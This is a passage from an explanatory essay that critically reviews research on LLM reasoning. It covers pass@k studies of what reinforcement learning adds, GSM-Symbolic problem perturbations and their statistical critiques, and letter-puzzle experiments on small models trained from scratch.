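With their values for GPT-4o, $\epsilon_0$ is about 2% and $c$ is 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives an accuracy of 77% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. A constant error rate that also gave 50% at 22 steps would give 73% at 10 and 39% at 30, so the growth in the error rate makes only a modest difference over this range. In a plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon*, the researchers write that accuracy collapses beyond the threshold, but these figures show a gradual decline that crosses 50% there.

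Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the attention mechanism, citing as evidence that further training on reasoning traces of optimal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. This result makes such training look unpromising as a remedy, but it doesn't show that large-scale reinforcement learning would help as little. They also concede that the capacity they calculate for attention is far larger than the puzzles require, so a shortage of total capacity can't explain the errors.

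If such a limit is real, it is evidence about what networks of this kind can do without tools. A claim that AI progress has stalled must also hold for systems that use tools. Even if no network ever got past thirty unaided steps, those systems could keep improving as models learned to write better programs and check their results more carefully.

A limit on neural networks implies a plateau only if the remaining tasks can't be handed to tools, or if models won't learn to use tools well enough. Either could turn out to be true. No standard program can judge whether a research plan is worth pursuing, and a model that makes hundreds of tool calls can lose track of its task, just as it can in a long list of moves. Evidence of such a plateau would be that systems with tools had stopped improving at long tasks from one generation to the next. Apple's study can't provide that evidence because the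 models it tested had no tools.

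## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability: the pass@k study

Apple's researchers tested finished models, so their results show little about what reinforcement learning had contributed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined that contribution by testing base models and their trained versions on the same problems. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, was posted in April 2025, two months before Apple's. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't enable it to solve problems that the base model can't.

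### What pass@k measures

With one attempt per problem, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With larger k, it measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A researcher could draw k answers to each problem and see whether any is correct, but the score would depend heavily on luck. Yue and colleagues used a standard estimator with less noise. They drew *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

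$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k answers out of n, and the numerator counts the picks with only wrong answers. The fraction is the chance that k randomly picked answers are all wrong. If 2 of 128 answers are correct and k is 64, the fraction is (64 × 63)/(128 × 127), or about 25%, so the problem scores about 75%. When k equals n, a problem scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of a pass@k curve at its largest k can depend on one answer in a thousand.

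Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model has a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. After training, the model has a 90% chance per attempt on six of the problems and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The trained model gains almost nothing after its second attempt, because it has already solved the six problems it can solve. The base model has some chance of solving each problem, so its score keeps rising and passes the trained model's at the eighteenth attempt.

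The trained model is still far better for someone who takes one answer per problem, because it gets 5.4 of the ten problems right on average, against 0.5 for the base model. The base model's higher score at 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can generate all those answers and recognise the correct one, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. A student who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick it out. Taking the most common answer won't necessarily help either, since a correct answer that appears 5% of the time can easily be outnumbered by a common wrong one.

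The curves cross in this example because training reduced the model's chance of solving four problems to zero. If training had left that chance at 5%, the trained model would score 99.8% at 100 attempts, and the curves would meet near the top without crossing. Curves that meet suggest that training added no new solutions, and a crossing suggests that it also lost some.

### What Yue and colleagues found

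For mathematics, the pass@k study compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. It used six benchmarks, ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. It drew 128 answers per problem for most of the larger sets and 1,024 for the AIME and another small competition set. The study ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but the starting models there had already been fine-tuned, so they were not true base models.

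The base models typically caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Models with stronger training started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME, but the base models eventually overtook them too.

With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the two 2024 AIME exams, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. On MATH-500, with 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved 18 problems that the trained version missed, and the trained version solved 5 that the base model missed.

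In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and set aside 821 others for testing. They trained it with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
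| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, by which point pass@256 had fallen by less than a point. By step 450 it had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. At 256 attempts, three of the five other algorithms the researchers tried matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems, and all six algorithms beat it on MATH-500, by 1 to 6 problems out of 500. The paper's statement that base models consistently surpass trained ones across all benchmarks is therefore too strong. The paper has better evidence that the curves converge than that they cross.

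Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring their *perplexity* under the base model, which is low when the base model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, like the answers that the base model itself tends to write. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, and perplexity averages over a whole answer, so a new idea could be hard to detect. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single step to which the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

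### From convergence to a ceiling

A model learns nothing from the correctness reward on problems that it never solves in training. Together with the pass@k results, this suggests that training can make a solution that appears once in a hundred attempts appear almost every time, but can't produce a solution that never appears. Accuracy on the first attempt would then rise toward the base model's pass@k and stop. On this view, reasoning training brings out abilities that the model already has from pretraining, so the gains must eventually end.

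Yue and colleagues encouraged part of this reading. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they write that their results show an "upper bound" and that harder problems may require a new way of training. But they also deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base, and add that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. In their slides for NeurIPS, where the paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award, they limit the claim to current methods "in the open-source community" and describe the training as highly useful in practice. They doubt only that it has yet produced anything like AlphaGo's move 37, which the Go-playing program discovered for itself and human experts had not expected.

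Even if the ceiling exists, the models in the study were far below it. After 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.3% of the test problems on one attempt, while its base version solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. Training would have to more than double the model's single-attempt accuracy to reach that limit. Yue and colleagues point out this gap themselves, as a sign of how inefficient existing algorithms are.

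The measured limit of the base model's ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. Another group had reported four AIME problems that its trained model solved within 64 attempts and the base model did not. Yue and colleagues gave the base model more attempts, and it solved three of the problems within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120. They take this as evidence that the model already had the ability before training. Training still produced a large practical gain, since few people would call a model capable of solving a problem if it succeeds once in 5,000 tries.

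A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so one can always claim that a solution was already there in the base model. Yue and colleagues answer that the size of the probability matters. If a base model finds the solution once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, reinforcement learning can find it too, given millions of samples, but at one in ten billion it almost certainly won't. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes "already there" a matter of degree that depends on how many samples training can use.

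The study also tested *distillation*, in which a small model learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. This model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. A model limited in what it can learn from its own answers can therefore still learn more from a better teacher, and developers can also start with a better base model.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once, and a model that can rule out some of the numbers would do better. Lucky guesses probably help base models more than trained ones, because trained models repeat the same wrong answers more often.

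Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursue this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning that led to it is also correct. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter score at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Its lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

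The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and the AMC23 competition set, where the base model soon found correct solutions with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues suggest that these problems are easy or that the model saw them in pretraining. They found no improvement on Minerva, which they attribute to training data that contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their score therefore overturns the original result on the two AIME exams, but not on every benchmark.

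The result also depends on how the reasoning is judged. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They had it grade each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The grading model might still rate the careful, explicit style of a model trained with reinforcement learning higher than a base model's untidy working, even when both are right.

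Yue and colleagues had also checked whether some of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky answers were not confined to base models.

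One solution that their paper prints as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the base model uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A lenient judge might accept the solution because the method is right, but a strict one would reject it for the arithmetic.

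Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a reward for the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. With a large group of answers to each problem, the average learning signal for correct reasoning is

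$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever correct reasoning is likelier than incorrect reasoning to end in the right answer, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the argument needs the model to produce correct reasoning some of the time. It explains how a rare ability becomes a reliable one, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute, and says nothing about how a model could acquire an ability it never shows.

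Lucky answers, which are Wen and colleagues' explanation, probably account for a good part of the AIME result, but they can't explain the programming results. A program has to pass every test, which is almost impossible by luck, and Yue and colleagues report the same pattern there. In one printed sample of their programming results, the starting model solved four problems that the trained model missed, and missed one that the trained model solved.

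### Longer training

Another reply is that the models Yue and colleagues tested had not trained for long enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue this in *ProRL* (2025), claiming in the title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. They found new patterns of reasoning after training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

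In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training lowered pass@256. But the run used only 2,000 problems, with 256 per step, so over 450 steps the model trained on each one about 58 times. Its accuracy on those problems kept rising, while accuracy on the test problems barely changed after step 150. The model seems to have been memorising a small set of problems, and the run is a poor test of long training on varied ones.

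*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar experiment, which trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the dataset. The model's pass@k fell far below its starting level with GRPO and another common algorithm, but with a different training objective it stayed above the base model's for much of the run. The loss at high k therefore depends partly on the algorithm and isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

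The evidence that reinforcement learning expands reasoning ability is still mixed. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with *ProRL*, which argued for expansion. Across the benchmarks it examined, the problems that models solved only before training outnumbered those they solved only after it. The trained models' final answers also became more alike, even in some cases where the wording became more varied.

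A model might learn to solve problems it always fails by training on easier ones first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training in stages, on the grounds that standard training gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small, solvable steps can build long solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve the long one about 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution, so on long problems an improvement in reliability can also be a new ability.

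### Larger models and other kinds of task

Yue and colleagues could not compare DeepSeek-V3's base model with R1-Zero, which would have been their most informative test of scale. They describe the comparison as under way on their project page, but explain in a later version of the paper that they could generate only about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, generating 1,024 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 30 problems would take more than two months.

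The researchers also tested Magistral-Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier at the time. With one attempt per problem, it solved about 7 more problems than its starting model on the 2024 AIME and 8 more on the 2025 exam. Its advantage shrank steadily as the number of attempts grew, until little or none was left. This is their best evidence that the pattern is not limited to small models, although it comes from 60 problems whose answers a model can guess.

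Studies from 2026 have found the opposite pattern in some settings. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learns to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications that a computer can run. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems that the earlier model had missed and missed one that the earlier model had solved. The gap was still narrowing, but each doubling of attempts raised the earlier model's score by less, from 5.8 points down to 2.7. If that continued, its score would level off at around 90%. The earlier model had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how well a raw base model would have done.

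Results also differ for *agents*, models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with several algorithms and with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the curves crossed in the reverse direction in one category of tool-using tasks, where the base model was slightly better on one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%) and the trained model was 4 points better on 64. The paper concludes that the base agent could not solve the extra problems in any number of attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to establish that. Still, Yue and colleagues had named interaction over several turns as a likely way past the limit, and these results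 suggest that they were right.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the model has already been fine-tuned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining, and the model's GSM8K scores rose at both 1 and 32 attempts. When the model was fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent. Thirty-two attempts is a low number for this comparison, though, because Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only with more attempts.

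On questions that test factual memory, however, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the advantage of trained models kept narrowing as the number of attempts rose to 256. One would expect this, because practice at answering can only help a model recall facts it has already learned.

These experiments are all much smaller than the training runs of the leading commercial models, whose base versions are mostly unavailable to outsiders. But they show that reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to convergence, which is common when a model answers mathematics questions in a single response and less common when it can act, see the result and try something else.

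### Apple's comparison

Shojaee and colleagues cite the pass@k study, but their own results only partly match its findings. Reasoning and standard models had similar pass@k on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles and on both AIME exams, with a larger lead on the newer exam.

Yue and colleagues gave each model the same number of attempts, whereas Apple's researchers gave each model the same total number of tokens, which allowed the standard models more attempts. This makes the reasoning models' lead on medium-sized puzzles more impressive.

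The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and the standard mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because it can't show which part of the training produced the advantage. Both are finished chat models, not base models, and DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

The wider gap on the 2025 AIME matches Wen and colleagues' result, and contamination could explain both. If a model has seen an exam's answers, it may recall one after enough attempts, and its pass@k will then overstate its ability. But Magistral-Medium's advantage shrank on the 2025 exam too, so contamination can't be the only reason base models catch up.

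The medium-sized puzzles test whether a model can get a long series of moves right, which short-answer exams can't do. A model that gets 90% of its moves right would finish the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi about once in 650,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.5% right would finish it about half the time. Both models might already contain the solution in Yue and colleagues' sense, but the first would not produce it in any practical number of attempts.

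## Altered problems and small purpose-built models: two tests of generalisation

Yue and colleagues asked what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. A more basic question is how well any model can solve problems unlike those in its training data. Researchers study this with a *distribution shift*, in which the test problems differ in kind from the training problems. A model that has learned a method should be able to apply it to unfamiliar problems, while one that has only learned what solutions to familiar problems look like should do worse as the problems become less familiar.

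Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered school problems that models had probably seen in training. Apple released the study eight months before "The Illusion of Thinking", and the two papers share four authors. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

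### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues started from GSM8K, whose word problems need only the four basic arithmetic operations. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 new problems from each. A pupil who can solve the original can solve every new version in the same way.

The researchers also made harder versions of the problems by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the price to $24. Adding a second clause that gives a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces it to $18.

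Another version adds a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

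The study covered 25 models, most of them small. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of them:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
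| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score by about 8 points but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's, and o1-mini scored slightly higher on the new problems than on the originals. The extra clauses sharply lowered the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview's. Every model scored lower on problems with the irrelevant statement than on the same kind of problem without it. The drop was 63 points for Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview.

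The full table of results seems to contain copying errors. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores and standard deviations in four columns, although their scores on the original problems differ by 13 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. This is a version of claim (b), that models fail because they cannot reason. The evidence for it has to come mainly from the problems with added irrelevant statements, because the drop in accuracy from changing names and numbers is small and has other possible causes.

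### Luck and larger numbers

A score on 100 problems depends partly on luck. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88% of the original problems right and 82.1% of the new ones. If its true accuracy on both were 82%, it would score 88 or more on a set of 100 about 7% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original problems as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. In a revision, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

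Ivanova's group treats each answer as a trial that the model passes with some probability. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation between versions is a sign of poor reasoning. Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 sets of new problems had a standard deviation of 3 points. The figure would be about 4 points if the model had an equal and independent chance of solving each problem. It would be close to zero for Mirzadeh's ideal reasoner.

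The variation shows that the model is unreliable, but it isn't evidence that the model copies patterns, because a model that reasons correctly and sometimes makes mistakes would vary too. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would vary very little on such simple problems, but they did not test any people.

Most models did worse on the new problems than on the originals. This shared drop is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models' scores would fall together.

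Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found one reason why the originals may be easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to their original range, but the new problems contain larger ones. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as numerals in each problem:

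$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The kiwi problem contains 44 and 58, so its score is 1.64 + 1.76, or about 3.4. Each extra digit in a number adds one to the score.

Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each template its own level of difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change between the original and new problems, and differences in the size of the numbers accounted for half of those cases. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant drop with any of four new prompts, which reworded the worked examples or asked for a Python function instead of a written solution.

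Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not explain the drop, because 98.3% of Gemma2-9b-it's calculations on the new problems were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But on a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, about a quarter of an 8-point drop.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a change of a few points. Some models probably did better on problems they had seen. But the effect is too small and uneven to show that language models in general only repeat what they have seen.

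### Whether the irrelevant statement is irrelevant

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant statements, where the drops are far too large to be due to chance. Another objection to these problems is that people usually mention things in a question for a reason, and almost every number in a school problem matters. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have guessed that the questioner wanted them left out.

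This excuse is more plausible for some problems than for others. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview removed the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" makes that mistake understandable, because it suggests that the donation affects the answer. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices and has to pay $291. The problem includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview reduced all of them by 10% and answered $261.90. A careful reader would be unlikely to think that the question asked for last year's prices.

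Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples containing irrelevant statements that the solutions ignored. If the models had only misjudged what the questioner wanted, these examples should have corrected them. Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is good evidence against that explanation for those two models, but both are small.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 retest with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems containing irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style for the retest. On the 945 usable problems, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original study.

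They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each of the 945 added statements was truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117. On those, accuracy dropped by at most 2 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information mattered.

The filter makes that conclusion less secure because GPT-5.5 may have rejected the statements that tend to confuse language models, leaving a test that would be easy for any of them. One rejected statement mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before. Most people would ignore that when asked for today's price, just as they would ignore last year's prices in Liam's problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the statements instead, it accepted about 36% of them, and the two models often disagreed. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero, which makes the result less dependent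 on one judge, though both judges were language models.

The retest shows that recent models can ignore extra information when it is clearly irrelevant, such as a discount for a larger order than the one in question. It doesn't show how they compare with people on borderline cases. Giving people the same 945 problems would settle that, and if a statement misled most of them, the question would be at fault.

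Newer models' good scores on the problems with new names and numbers are also harder to interpret, because Apple published those problems in 2024 and the models may have trained on them. *GSM-SEM*, a 2026 benchmark, deals with this by generating new variants on every run. It also changes a problem's objects and relationships, and often its underlying facts, while keeping the calculation the same. Memorising only the wording of a problem would help a model much less with these variants than with ones where only a name changes.

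### Letter puzzles and models trained from scratch

Mirzadeh and colleagues could only guess what their models had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues, at Arizona State University, removed that uncertainty by training models on nothing but puzzles they had generated themselves. Each puzzle consists of a short string of letters and one or more operations to apply to it. The two main operations are:

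- F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z.
- F2 moves the first letter to the end.

Suppose the puzzle is APPL with F1 followed by F2. F1 turns A into N, each P into C, and L into Y, which gives NCCY. F2 then moves the N to the end, so the answer is CCYN. The training data contains the puzzle, the intermediate step (NCCY with F2 still to be applied), and the answer. The intermediate step stands in for a reasoning trace.

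The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested them on puzzles that differed from the training data in the operations, the length or the format:

| Change from training | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 0.01% |
| One unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

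The zero scores on unfamiliar operations show very little. If F2 never appears in training, the model has no way to learn what it means, and a person given the same examples could not solve the puzzle either.

The new combinations are a fairer test, because the model was trained on both operations. In one experiment, the training data contained F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1, and the test was F2 twice. The models always produced the right intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer.

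An example from a similar test shows how this happens. The model had trained only on F1 followed by F2, and was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then gave the remaining operation as F2, which had always come next in training, and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because moving each letter 13 places twice brings back the original letter.

This is a real failure to generalise, although the training data encouraged it. In the experiment with three combinations, F1 came second every time F2 came first. A model that learned "after F2, do F1" would score perfectly in training and fail the test, and nothing in the data favoured the general rule. With twenty operations there would be 400 pairs, and memorising what usually comes next would work much less well. Zhao and colleagues also tried a third operation, which reverses the string, and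 fewer than 10% of whole solutions were correct. But they paired it only with F2, so there were still just four combinations.

Models that had trained on F1 then F2 got every answer right when the test reversed the order, but every intermediate string wrong, because they kept to the order used in training. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer: APPL becomes CCYN by way of either NCCY or PPLA. With F2 and the reversal, where the order does matter, no answers were correct. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the steps the problem required. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell makes a compatible point about large reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), where she says that writing out the reasoning improves their accuracy, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the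 model.

### Changes of length and format

The models also kept to the lengths they had seen in training. One trained only on four-letter strings was asked to apply F1 and F2 to IGLLQ, and it wrote the four-letter TYYV instead of the correct answer, TYYDV. Models trained only on two-step puzzles likewise failed one-step puzzles. Part of the problem with string length came from how the researchers arranged the training data. The models handled new lengths better when the researchers joined training examples together and cut the text into blocks, so that the lengths varied.

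To test changes in format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the puzzle, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of it. But some of these changes remove information. If a meaningless symbol replaces the second letter of APPL, nobody can tell from the puzzle what the letter was, so it isn't obvious what a correct answer would be.

Very little further training was needed to repair some of the failures. Models quickly learned new combinations of operations when examples amounting to 0.015% of the data were added. For scale, 0.015% of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings is about 69. Zhao and colleagues describe such training as a patch that widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model an abstract method. But a model that had learned nothing general about F1 and F2 would presumably need far more examples, so the speed of the repair suggests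 that the models had already learned something they could reuse.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem in Zhao and colleagues' paper limits how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training data:

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\mathrm{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training problems, and $B$ is the largest possible error on one problem. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different the two sets of problems are, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

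This is an upper limit on error, so it guarantees good results when the test resembles the training data but doesn't predict poor results when the two differ. Once TV reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least $B$, the largest possible error, so the limit no longer rules anything out. In the test with new combinations, no test puzzle could occur in training, so TV is 1. The theorem would hold there even for a model that solved every puzzle, so the evidence that models fail under a distribution shift comes entirely from the experiments.

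### From letter puzzles to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The Decoder repeated the phrase to a wider audience in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. Zhao and colleagues extend their conclusion to large language models, arguing that these learn by the same basic process and so should have the same weakness, even if their enormous training data makes it harder to see.

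The best support for this is that the training data was controlled, so there is no doubt about which problems were new to the models. When a commercial model fails a puzzle, critics can dispute whether it had seen the puzzle before. The failures were also similar across two model designs and across sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

Applying these results to frontier models is still a large step, probably more because those models have much broader training than because they are larger. A model trained on only two operations and strings of one length can't learn that operations can combine freely or that strings can be longer. Frontier models are trained on much of the public web, which contains countless examples of people combining instructions. They may have learned something general about following instructions, and the letter experiments can't show whether they have.

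The training method also differs. Zhao and colleagues' models learned to copy one fixed solution for each puzzle, with no reinforcement learning to reward correct answers reached in other ways. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to recheck its work through that kind of reward. A model that rechecks its work might catch an F2 it had written where the puzzle had F1. The letter models' training data contained no examples of a mistake being made and then corrected.

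A later revision of the paper reports tests on two much larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on the puzzles. Both solved every puzzle that used a familiar combination of operations. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.5% and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step puzzles, both failed every one-step puzzle.

These results show that size and ordinary pretraining don't prevent the failure. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one narrow format. That much repetition could teach a model to write two steps regardless of the question, even if it could follow the instructions before. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of narrow fine-tuning than about the model's abilities without it.

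A more direct test would be to explain F1 and F2 in plain words to a large reasoning model, without fine-tuning it, and then test it on new combinations and lengths. Zhao and colleagues mention that large models gave random answers to their puzzles, but a symbol such as F2 means nothing to a model without an explanation. If a model failed even with the explanation, the comparison with the small models would be much more convincing.

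In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke complains that people keep asking whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "really" reasoning, which he considers the least interesting question about it. He would rather know how accurately the written steps reflect the process inside the model. The two questions are hard to separate completely, because the letter experiments produced right answers with wrong steps, and that result bears on both.

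Nobody outside the companies knows what frontier models were trained on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test is from a commercial model's training data. Without such a measure, anyone can say that a model succeeded because the problem was familiar or failed because it was new, and no result could prove them wrong. Researchers can test the idea only when they control the training data, as in the letter experiments, or can at least be confident that a problem and its solution method are new.

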